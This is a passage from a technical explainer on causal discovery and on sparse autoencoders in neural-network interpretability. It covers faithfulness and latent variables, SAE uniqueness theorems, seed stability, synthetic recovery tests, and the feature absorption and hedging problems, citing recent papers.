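| Raise X by 1 while holding Z fixed | Y falls by 1 | Y stays the same |

The most obvious experiment, changing X and watching Y, fails. A researcher has to intervene on Z or Y, or block the indirect path by holding Z fixed.

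Two kinds of background knowledge can replace the experiment. If the researcher knows that X comes before Z and Z before Y, only one ordering is left, and step 2 of the algorithm gives all three edges. If the researcher instead knows that the effects are linear and the noise is not Gaussian, the two-edge graph can be ruled out, because the error in its prediction of Z depends on Y, which would not happen if the graph were correct.

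The choice of independence test can also matter. In *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) give a three-variable example in which two directly linked variables have zero correlation but are dependent, because the noise is not Gaussian. A test for correlation alone would miss the link, while a test for any kind of dependence could find it. They argue that researchers treat faithfulness as the standard assumption largely by convention, since nobody can test it and equally plausible alternatives exist.

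### Hidden common causes

Counting becomes harder when the graph may contain latents. A hidden common cause makes all its effects depend on one another. A graph without the latent must then join every pair of effects, a pattern that *Learning the Dimensionality of Hidden Variables* (2013) uses as a sign that a latent is missing. The number of edges depends on how many effects there are:

| Observed effects | Edges with no latent | Edges with one latent |
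|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |

With four or more effects, the rule "fewest latents" favours the graph without a latent, and "fewest edges" favours the graph with one. In a linear model, the data can help decide between the graphs. If one latent explains all the covariances among the effects, they satisfy the same kind of product rule as in the determinant test for a single drive: cov(1,2) × cov(3,4) = cov(1,3) × cov(2,4). The six-edge graph without a latent can also fit covariances that violate this rule, so data that satisfy it support the latent.

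Three effects are too few for this test, and both counts can then lead to merging. Suppose three independent hidden causes each affect a different pair of three questionnaire answers. If every cause and every noise term has variance one and every link has strength one, each answer has variance 3 and each pair has covariance 1. A single latent with variance one and links of strength one would give the same variances and covariances if each noise term had variance 2. If the variables are Gaussian, no amount of data could distinguish the two models. Following either rule would mean choosing the single-latent model, which has three edges instead of six, and merging three causes into one.

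The two rules can also disagree when every model under comparison has latents. Markham and Grosse-Wentrup (2019), in *Measurement Dependence Inducing Latent Causal Models*, study cases such as questionnaires, where the answers don't affect one another and all the dependence between them comes from hidden causes. In one of their examples, with eight measured variables, the model with the fewest latents differs from the model with the fewest edges, and they see no principled way to choose between the two models. Even the minimum number of latents can exceed the number of measured variables, as in another example where six measured variables need at least seven latents.

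Ng, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models*, instead count the independent ways in which a graph lets the observed covariances vary. This count can be smaller than the number of parameters. For example, a latent variable with two observed effects has four parameters (two link strengths and two noise variances), but the data provide only two variances and one covariance, which can't determine all four. Their method looks for the graph with the smallest count among those that fit the data. To guarantee a correct result, though, they have to assume a broader version of faithfulness, in which no equation among the covariances holds by accident.

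A more cautious approach is to remove an edge only when the observed data justify it, as *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (2023) recommends. The resulting graph may have more edges than necessary, but this approach avoids treating a lack of evidence for a link as evidence that there is none.

### How common are near-cancellations?

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has probability zero if the strengths of effects are drawn at random from a continuous range, because a direct effect would have to equal exactly −ab. But in a finite sample, a correlation close to zero looks the same as zero.

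In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) simulated random graphs with ten variables, each with about two neighbours, and drew the strength of every edge uniformly between −1 and 1. They then looked for correlations, with or without other variables held fixed, that should not be zero but were close to it. Nearly all the graphs had at least one below 0.1 in size, about 90 per cent had at least one below 0.01, and about 70 per cent had at least one below 0.001. To have even a 50 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.01 at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study needs about 38,000 observations.

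These figures overstate how often effects cancel. A graph counts if even one of its many possible correlations is near zero, and some correlations are near zero because an effect is weak or passes through several weak links. When Uhler and colleagues excluded weak edges, the problem shrank considerably in graphs with only one path between any two variables, but it hardly changed in graphs with many paths, because strong effects can cancel too.

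The sparsest permutation algorithm tolerates some of these errors, and in Raskutti and Uhler's simulations with up to eight variables it found the correct links more often than its competitors. But in a chain of four variables, one test that wrongly indicates a dependence between the two ends can force an extra edge into every ordering. A simpler method that deletes an edge after finding any independence could still get the chain right.

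Some systems produce cancellations regularly. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, points to control systems, such as thermostats and the processes that keep body temperature steady. When the weather turns cold, a good thermostat adds almost exactly enough heat to make up for it. Kennaway simulated a simple controller of this kind, in which a disturbance and the controller's output together determine the quantity it controls:

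| Pair of variables | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled quantity | Yes | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled quantity | Yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and output | No | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 in these simulations as indistinguishable from zero. A researcher who drew an edge wherever two variables correlate would connect the weather to the heating and leave the room's temperature unconnected. With perfect measurements, the researcher could still detect the relationship, because the controlled quantity is exactly the sum of the other two variables. But modest noise in measuring the disturbance reduces the correlation between that sum and the controlled quantity from 1 to 0.13.

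A thermostat is a feedback loop, so it falls outside the theorems about graphs without loops. It is still a good objection to the argument that cancellation has probability zero, because the causal strengths in such a system are not random. An engineer or natural selection has set them to keep something constant. Backup components in neural networks, which compensate when another component stops working, raise a similar problem.

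Changing the disturbance while the controller is running is misleading because the controlled quantity barely moves. Kennaway notes that this lack of response can itself suggest a causal connection if we would otherwise expect the disturbance to have an effect. Turning the heating off and letting the weather change would show the connection directly.

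## When sparse dictionary learning recovers a network's features

Counting edges recovers a causal graph only under certain assumptions, and counting a neural network's features has a similar limitation. Researchers usually look for features by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Under some conditions, only one sparse dictionary fits the network's activations. But those conditions describe an ideal dictionary, and training often finds a different one, even on artificial data whose features the researchers chose.

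### More features than dimensions

The usual model treats each activation as a sum of feature directions. If x is an activation, a list of d numbers, then

x = Az.

Each of the M columns of A is a unit vector in the direction of one feature, and z lists how strongly each feature is active. For a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon, z might have positive entries for tennis, each player and England, and zeros almost everywhere else.

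Networks seem to represent many more features than they have dimensions. When M is greater than d, infinitely many lists z can produce the same x, so x alone doesn't determine which features are active. Requiring z to be sparse can leave only one possible list. Suppose no input activates more than K features, and two lists z and z′ with at most K non-zero entries each give the same x. Then A(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2K non-zero entries. If every set of 2K columns of A is linearly independent, z − z′ must be zero, so z and z′ are equal.

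For example, suppose three features in a plane point east, north and north-east. If only one feature can be active at a time, an activation to the north-east must come from the north-east feature. If two can be active, it could equally come from the east and north features together.

### How an SAE learns a dictionary

This argument takes the directions as known. An SAE has to learn them, along with a way of computing z from x:

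1. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative results with zero. This gives the latents' activations, z.
2. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's direction and adds up the results, plus a constant vector, to give a reconstruction x̂.
3. The training procedure adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce a loss, and repeats this over millions of activations.

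With an L1 penalty, the loss has the same form as in older dictionary learning, averaged over inputs:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The decoder's directions must each have length one. Otherwise, halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

The L1 penalty also makes latents activate too weakly. Suppose a single latent has exactly the right direction and its feature has strength c. The loss at activation z is then (c − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = c − λ/2. If c is below λ/2, the latent doesn't activate at all.

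A TopK SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty. It keeps the k largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns the threshold above which a latent counts as active. Matryoshka SAEs train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

Whichever version they use, researchers have to choose the number of latents and, through λ or k, roughly how many can be active, but they don't know M or K for a real network.

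### When only one dictionary fits

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) proved in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that under two conditions there is no serious alternative to the true dictionary. They also checked the proof by computer.

One condition is that the directions are well separated. For some fixed γ between 0 and 1, every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries must satisfy

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖.

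This is stronger than linear independence, because it also prevents very different lists from producing almost the same activation.

The other condition is that every set of K features must occur together in the inputs, with strengths that vary freely. Formally, for every set S of K features, no finite collection of subspaces with fewer than K dimensions can contain all the lists z whose non-zero entries lie in S.

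Now suppose that another well-separated dictionary, with m latents and at most k active at once, also rebuilds every activation exactly. Then:

- k is at least K;
- if m = M and k = K, the two dictionaries are the same apart from the order of their latents;
- if m is less than M, k is at least 2K.

So removing even one latent from the dictionary means at least doubling the maximum number active on an input.

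The proof of the last point starts from richness. Any K true directions span a K-dimensional space, and the rival dictionary has to reconstruct inputs throughout that space using k latents at a time. A finite number of lower-dimensional spaces can't cover it, so one set of k rival directions must span all of it. Each true direction is therefore a combination of a few rival directions. Because the true directions are independent, any group of up to 2K of them uses at least as many rival directions as it has members. Any group of up to K true directions uses at most k rival directions. If k is less than 2K, a matching argument from graph theory then pairs each true direction with a different rival direction, so the rival dictionary has at least M latents.

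The bound is much higher if the true directions are random. For almost every choice of directions, a smaller dictionary with more than d latents needs

k ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(M − m)/M.

With 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary with 10 per cent fewer latents would need more than 300 active on some input.

Which features count as true under the theorem also depends heavily on the inputs. In the earlier example of pictures with three shapes and three colours, suppose the network adds a colour direction to a shape direction, each at a fixed strength. The nine-latent dictionary of combinations satisfies both conditions with K = 1, so by the theorem's standard "red square" is a true feature of this collection and "red" isn't. The six-latent dictionary of separate shapes and colours fails the richness condition, because no picture shows two colours, or a strong red with a faint square. If the strengths of colour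 and shape varied independently, one latent per picture could no longer rebuild the activations.

### Dictionaries that are too small

A real network probably has more features than any SAE has latents, so exact reconstruction is impossible. Peng and colleagues argue that an undersized dictionary still mostly won't fill up with merged features, and illustrate this with someone who must describe each day using a very small vocabulary. Every day they see a tree by a sidewalk, so the word "sidewalktree" saves both vocabulary and effort. But describing a tree on its own then takes a second word, "nosidewalk". The vocabulary is now as large as one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and an isolated tree takes two words instead of one. A bare sidewalk would need yet another word, because "nosidewalk" can only remove sidewalks.

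Their recovery principle makes this precise. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features except the m most common. A dictionary with m latents recovers feature i, approximately, if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m),

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. Larger dictionaries should therefore recover more and more features, starting with the most common. The proof assumes that exactly K features are active on each input, that the dictionary uses the same K, and that no feature always comes with another. (A modified version allows features that occur only with a broader parent feature.)

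The guarantee is weak. If a feature's share falls with the square of its rank, a dictionary with m latents is guaranteed to recover only about √m features, up to a constant factor, or roughly 100 for 10,000 latents. Peng and colleagues found much better recovery in simulations, where they trained TopK SAEs on up to 4,096 known features in 512 dimensions, with eight active at a time.

The principle also applies only to dictionaries whose reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It describes what such a dictionary would contain but doesn't establish whether training finds one.

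### Stability across sizes and training data

If the principle holds for real networks, SAEs of different sizes should share many latents. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, networks that turn a text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million vectors from each model. They counted two latents as a match if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7 (about 45 degrees or less), and a latent as persistent if it had a match in every larger SAE.

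| Latents in the SAE | Persist, Gemini model | Persist, Nemotron model | Match in an SAE of the same size with another random seed, Gemini model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

The main result, that about 70 per cent of latents persist, comes from the SAEs with 4,096 latents. The share is lower for SAEs with 32,768, even though their latents have to be matched in only two larger SAEs instead of five. The number of persistent latents still rises with size, from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881 in the Gemini model, as the principle predicts. Common latents were also more likely to persist. In the three largest SAEs tested for persistence, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80 to 92 per cent of the time.

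This is good evidence that a larger SAE does not just replace every latent with narrower ones. Its support for the theory is harder to judge, because the theorem does not give a usable value for C, so no particular percentage would have refuted the theory.

Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five mixtures of data, some built from Wikipedia and some not. Between any two mixtures, 26 to 59 per cent of latents matched. For comparison, they used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Typically about 1 per cent of these directions matched, and never more than 15 per cent. They take this to show that similar data can't fully explain the overlap between SAEs. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because principal components with nearly equal variance can rotate freely, so they may differ even between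 similar datasets.

### Disagreement between random seeds

Training starts from random weights, so a different seed can produce a different dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the latents one to one to maximize average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

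Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent of their latents. Two with 131,072 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and higher values of k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

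These results fit the last column of the table above better than they might seem to. In both studies, small dictionaries agree more than large ones, as one would expect if training reliably finds common features and fills the remaining latents differently each time. But the latents that differ aren't all noise, so a single run can evidently miss features that people would find meaningful. For example, one Pythia SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and the closest latent in the other SAE was unrelated.

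The amount of training data matters too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares BatchTopK SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. An SAE trained on 5 million activations came fairly close to the reference in reconstruction but matched only 2 per cent of its latents. With 50 million, reconstruction was nearly as good as the reference's, and the share of matched latents rose to 29 per cent.

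Ghosh and colleagues also describe a possible explanation from Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that latents that change with the random seed contribute little to reconstruction and lie in subspaces that reappear across seeds. Training may then determine which subspace a group of features occupies but not the axes within it. Two drives in Miller's table of thirst measures would be ambiguous in the same way.

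Agreement between runs doesn't prove recovery either. Two features that always occur together could produce the same merged latent in every run. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed across seeds more than TopK SAEs did, but TopK SAEs have done better on artificial data with known features.

### What training finds when the features are known

Ghosh and colleagues list four conditions that must hold for two SAEs trained on different amounts of data to converge on the same features. The SAEs must share an objective, and the data must be plentiful enough for the average loss to approach its true value. Training must come close to the lowest possible loss, and all dictionaries with the lowest loss must have the same features. When two SAEs for a real network disagree, it is hard to tell which condition has failed. Artificial data make this easier, because researchers can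 compare the latents with the features that produced the data.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and set it to use 20 per input, matching the data. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as recovery. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the features.

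They then made some features much more common than others, as in real networks. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common, as the recovery principle predicts. TopK's lead over BatchTopK is surprising, since the two differ only in whether the limit applies to each input or to the batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a strict limit on every input allows fewer alternative solutions.

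In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) tested the older SAE design, which uses an L1 penalty. The data contained 256 features, each a random direction in 64 dimensions. Each feature was active on one input in 32, so about eight were active at once. In some settings, certain features occurred only together with a partner, which made them rarer. Plascencia trained 20 SAEs in each of ten settings, varying the penalty, the dictionary size and the share of features with partners. An SAE achieved full recovery if each of the 256 features had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. A latent counted as a merge if it was very close to a combination of two features but not close to either one.

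None of the 200 SAEs recovered the full dictionary, and none contained a merge. Only 0.4 per cent of features had a matching latent. Yet the reconstructions were almost perfect, with an error of roughly 0.1 per cent of the activations' squared length or less. The SAEs did this by using far too many latents. In the setting where the directions came closest to the true ones, about 115 of the 256 latents were active on an average input, including those with extremely small activations, compared with about six true features. Plascencia calls this outcome a "diffuse phase".

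In that best setting, half the features had a latent with a cosine above about 0.73, and an average of 23 of the 256 had one above 0.9. Doubling the length of training barely changed the typical cosine. Plascencia then switched to the usual training method, which uses a small random batch at each step, and trained 20 SAEs in each of 165 settings. These 3,300 SAEs again produced no full recoveries and no merges. A third of them had only 128 latents and could not have recovered 256 features, but even in the best setting with 512 latents, the SAEs matched an average of 4.6 per cent of the features.

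Neither study contradicts the uniqueness theorem, which requires a dictionary to be both exact and sparse. The SAEs that failed in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment were sparse but left about 30 per cent of the variance unexplained. Plascencia's were nearly exact but far from sparse. They recovered almost no features, although a researcher judging by reconstruction alone would have rated them highest.

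It is unclear whether Plascencia's SAEs failed to minimise their loss, or whether the minimum itself is diffuse. There is some reason to suspect the minimum, because the encoder has to compute every latent's activation in one pass. If it just compares x with each true direction, an inactive feature typically picks up a stray signal of about 0.5 from the eight active ones, whose strengths are between 1 and 2. A sparse code from such an encoder would contain many errors. The largest penalty in the study was 0.01 per unit of activation, so a dense code that avoids those errors would probably have a lower loss. In that case better optimisation would not recover the features, and researchers would need a different encoder or a stricter limit on active latents.

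Earlier theory concentrated on ideal minimisers. When one of two features never occurs without the other, the best sparse dictionary merges them. Plascencia's SAEs never merged them, by his definition of merging, even when every feature belonged to such a pair. He notes that the theory assumes the best possible code for each input, whereas an SAE computes its code in a single encoder pass, so its results can differ from the theory's even if training works perfectly.

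### Random directions on a real network

Real activations come with no list of true features, so researchers rely on indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues checked whether these tests can detect an SAE that has learned little. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B but kept each latent's direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. These restricted SAEs explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for ordinary ones. Short descriptions of their latents predicted when the latents would be active almost as well (0.88 against 0.90). The restricted SAEs were also as good for changing one fact about a subject while leaving others alone (0.73 against 0.72). Restricted TopK SAEs remained competitive too, so the TopK SAE's success on artificial data may not carry over to real networks.

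The restriction still leaves room for learning, since a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of variance explained fell to 57 per cent. The experiment is still a strong argument against treating good scores on these tests as evidence of recovery, because a latent with a cosine of 0.6 to a feature would miss every threshold above.

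### Changes that make SAEs more repeatable

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE nearly identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and activations, apart from the order and sign of the latents. They proved that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable activations. For some dictionaries, any encoder can be replaced by another that is equally accurate but activates different latents on some inputs, just as an activation pointing north-east can come from one north-east feature or from a north feature and an east feature together. They also proved that runs will nearly agree if the reconstruction error is low, the inputs combine latents in varied ways, and the directions that the SAE uses together are well separated.

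These results motivate three changes to the TopK SAE:

- AbsTopK keeps the k activations that are largest in absolute value, so a latent can be negative and the dictionary doesn't need separate latents for opposite directions.
- An extra penalty pushes latents that are active together towards perpendicular directions.
- A multistep encoder revises its activations five times, taking account of the other active latents at each step.

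Nelson and colleagues added the changes one at a time and tested them on artificial data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, and on Pythia 160M. In the table, dictionary agreement is the average cosine between matched latents in two runs, ignoring sign. Code overlap is the share of latents active in either run that are active in both.

| Version | Artificial data: error | Dictionary agreement | Code overlap | Pythia: error | Dictionary agreement | Code overlap |
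|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With separation penalty | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With multistep encoder as well | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On the artificial data, the full set of changes gives almost perfect agreement. It also gives nearly exact reconstruction with a strict limit on active latents, a combination the SAEs in the two earlier experiments lacked. But part of the improvement over TopK comes from the choice of data. The artificial features could be negative or positive, and a TopK SAE with only positive activations would need twice as many latents to represent them.

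AbsTopK and the separation penalty left the dictionary about equally stable on these data, but the activations still differed between runs without the multistep encoder. To test whether the encoder caused these differences, Nelson and colleagues gave the AbsTopK dictionaries to a slower algorithm that searches for the best code for each input. Code overlap rose from 0.487 to 0.914, so the dictionaries were good enough and the one-pass encoder was the main cause of the differences.

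The multistep encoder had the opposite effect on Pythia. On both Pythia and an image model, DINOv2, it gave the lowest error but the least agreement between runs. AbsTopK alone gave the most stable dictionaries on both models. Nelson and colleagues attribute the multistep encoder's poor stability to optimisation, with different runs getting stuck in different solutions. Another possibility is that real activations aren't exact sums of a few fixed directions. Several dictionaries could then fit them equally well, and a more flexible encoder would have more ways to do so.

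## How sparsity merges features that occur together

The uniqueness theorem for sparse dictionaries assumes that every set of K features can be active without the others, but many features don't behave this way. Every comma is a punctuation mark, so a network that represents both properties should never have "comma" active without "punctuation mark". Researchers call the broader feature the parent and the narrower one the child. When a child never occurs without its parent, the sparsest dictionary differs from the true one.

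### A parent and a child

Suppose the parent's direction p and the child's direction c are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature has strength 1 when active. The parent is active on 25 per cent of inputs. The child is active on 5 per cent, and only when the parent is. The activation is therefore 0, p or p + c.

The true dictionary contains p and c. A rival dictionary keeps p but replaces c with the joint direction j = (p + c)/√2, and rebuilds p + c by activating j at √2. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, but the rival is sparser:

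| Input | Share of inputs | True dictionary: L0 | True dictionary: L1 | Joint dictionary: L0 | Joint dictionary: L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent alone | 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Neither dictionary has any reconstruction error, so even a tiny sparsity penalty favours the joint one. The joint dictionary merges the parent and child features in j, and splits the parent feature between p and j.

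In a 2026 research agenda that Plascencia describes, the mathematician Lionel Levine proved that the joint dictionary is the best possible one for two such features under an L1 penalty. The triangle inequality implies that, when a dictionary's directions have length one, the L1 penalty on any exact reconstruction is at least the length of the activation. That length is 1 for p and √2 for p + c, and the joint dictionary reaches the minimum in both cases. The general problem, with many correlated features and noise, is still open. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) asks mathematicians to work out when every optimal dictionary recovers the true directions and when it merges features that occur together.

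The result can change if the child sometimes occurs alone. Latents in a standard SAE can't be negative, so p and j can't reconstruct c exactly. Their best approximation activates j at 1/√2, which leaves half of c's squared length unexplained. Let q be the share of inputs with the child alone, and let each active latent add λ to the loss. The average loss is then λ(0.30 + q) for the true dictionary and λ(0.25 + q) + 0.5q for the joint one, so the joint one has the lower loss only if q is below 0.1λ. With λ = 0.1, the true dictionary has the lower loss once the child occurs alone on more than 1 per cent of inputs, or about one in six of the child's appearances.

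Adding a third latent would reverse the result again. Like the nine-latent dictionary of coloured shapes, a dictionary with p, c and j needs only one active latent on any input, no matter how often the child occurs alone.

The joint dictionary's advantage also depends on the relative strengths of the parent and child. If the child is half as strong as the parent, p + 0.5c needs two active latents in either dictionary, so L0 is the same, but L1 is still lower in the joint dictionary (1.21 against 1.5). If the child can be stronger than the parent, the joint dictionary fails, because reconstructing p + 2c would require a negative activation of p.

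A larger penalty can remove the children instead of the parent. Suppose k children of the same parent are active at once, and each child's direction is a shared family direction plus a separate part of length α, with these parts perpendicular to one another. Giving each child its own latent costs kλ and leaves no error. Using only the shared direction costs λ and leaves an error of kα². The shared direction is therefore cheaper when

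λ > α²k/(k − 1).

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give this formula as the boundary between the two outcomes. The formula predicted the change to within 15 per cent in all 30 artificial settings they tested.

### Absorption

Training can find the joint dictionary in practice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) generated activations from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One feature was active on 25 per cent of inputs and the others on 5 per cent each. They trained an SAE with four latents and a very small L1 coefficient (0.00003), and it recovered all four features when they were independent. They then made one of the rarer features occur only with the common one, matching the frequencies in the table above.

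The SAE still had a latent with the parent's direction, but this latent was inactive whenever the child was present. The child's latent pointed in the joint direction. The two independent features were unaffected. Chanin and colleagues call this fault absorption: a latent for a general feature fails to activate on some inputs that have the feature, because a narrower latent has taken over the general feature's direction on those inputs. (Plascencia's larger experiment, by contrast, produced no merges.)

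Absorption is easy to overlook because the inputs that activate the parent's latent all contain the right feature, and looking only at them doesn't reveal the inputs the latent misses. To find those missed inputs in a language model, researchers need a feature whose presence they can check independently. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, directly on the activations of Gemma-2-2B. They then compared the probes with the latents of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for that model.

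One SAE had a latent for words that start with S, but on "short" a latent specific to that word activated instead. The cosine between this latent's direction and that of a probe for S was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Setting it to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but had no significant effect if the researchers first removed the S direction from the latent. This is good evidence that the model was using the absorbed S direction to spell the word.

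They counted a word as a case of absorption if it passed three checks:

- the probe identified the first letter correctly;
- none of the main latents for that letter was active;
- a single other latent, aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer.

All the language-model SAEs they tested showed absorption, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents or a lower L0. The measure probably misses some cases, such as when several latents share the absorbed direction. But spelling may be unusually prone to absorption, since the word "short" always starts with S. Many other associations in language have exceptions, and the worked example suggests that a few exceptions can be enough to favour the true dictionary.

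Some splitting is less troublesome than absorption. One SAE had one latent for words that begin with a capital L and another for words that begin with a lower-case l. A researcher who finds both can combine them, whereas absorption leaves gaps with no obvious pattern.

### Hedging

Even if absorption is worse in larger dictionaries, a dictionary with too few latents has a different fault. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrated this with SAEs that had only one latent. The data contained two perpendicular features, A and B, in 50 dimensions. When B occurred only with A, at the same frequencies as before, the latent should ideally have represented only A, but its direction contained about a quarter as much of B as of A.

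The squared-error loss accounts for this figure. Suppose the latent points at an angle θ from A towards B and always has the best activation for the input. The average error is then

0.20 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ).

The error is 0.050 if the SAE's latent points exactly at A. It is lowest, at 0.038, when θ is about 13 degrees, where the direction contains 0.24 parts of B for every part of A. Tilting the latent toward B adds a little error on inputs with A alone but reduces a larger error on inputs with both.

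The experiment also covered looser relationships. A was active on 25 per cent of inputs throughout:

| Relationship | B active when A is | B active when A is not | Latent's direction | Effect of a stronger L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | A only | None needed |
| Nested | 20% | 0% | A plus some B | No improvement |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | A plus some B | Can restore A |
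| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | A minus some B | No improvement |

In the nested case, B occurs only when the latent is already active, so including B in the latent doesn't make it activate more often. Including a negative component of B when the features are negatively correlated doesn't either. Hedging causes extra activations, which the L1 penalty discourages, only when the correlation is positive. In that case, hedging disappeared when the L1 coefficient rose from 0.001 to 0.1. SAEs with two latents recovered both features in the correlated cases, but a second latent leads to absorption when the features are nested.

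In a real SAE, hedging should show up when researchers add latents. If an existing latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, adding a latent for that feature should remove that part from the existing latent. The researchers trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents and trained on 250 million more. They then measured how far the old latents had moved along the directions of the new ones, compared with SAEs that had the same extra training but no new latents. From this they subtracted the movement along 64 random directions.

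On Gemma-2-2B, with SAEs of 128 to 65,536 latents, the old latents' movement was much larger at 4,096 latents and below, but it never fell to zero. In one SAE, a new latent for links to style sheets in web pages took the most from an old latent for "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use. The trend with size is good evidence of hedging. The small movement that remains in the largest SAEs is less convincing, because a language model's activations vary far more in some directions than in others. New latents and any incidental movement of the old ones are both likely to lie along the high-variance directions.

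### Setting L0 too low or too high

An SAE can have enough latents in total but activate the wrong number at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that setting this number, called L0, incorrectly can make the SAE learn a bad dictionary. Researchers have usually treated L0 as a free choice that trades sparsity against accuracy.

Their main artificial data set had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. The most common was active on 34.5 per cent of inputs and the rarest on 5 per cent, with random correlations between them. About 11 features were active on an average input. BatchTopK SAEs trained on these data gave three different results:

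- With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed correlated features.
- With an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered all the features.
- With an L0 of 18, many latents were correct but others were mixtures.

With too few active latents, the SAE can't represent each feature separately, so it reduces its error by mixing into each latent parts of other features that are likely to be present at the same time. The SAE with an L0 of 5 had an average squared error of 2.73, while an SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from the true features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit, so a researcher who compared the two by reconstruction error would have rejected the correct one.

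In a smaller test with five features and a true L0 of 2, even an SAE that started at the true dictionary moved away from it when trained with an L0 of 1.8. The paper also proves that whenever L0 is below its true value, some small change to the true dictionary reduces the expected error. The direction in which L0 changes during training matters too. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 recovered the features, but one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 kept many of its mixed latents.

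Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating a language model's true L0 by choosing the L0 that gives the lowest average absolute cosine between pairs of directions in the dictionary. They use this measure because latents that contain parts of the same features point in similar directions. In their artificial data, the average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B, it was lowest near the L0 at which small sets of latents worked best as classifiers. They conclude that the L0 of most commonly used SAEs is too low.

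The agreement between the two measures supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it. If the true features of a language model are not close to perpendicular, the dictionary with the least similar latents may not be the correct one. A single L0 may not suit every layer of a model. *A is for Absorption* reports that Gemma Scope's latents matched first letters best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model's layers, and 50 to 100 in the second half.

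### Nested dictionaries

These faults make it hard to choose the size and sparsity of an SAE, because a change that reduces one can increase another:

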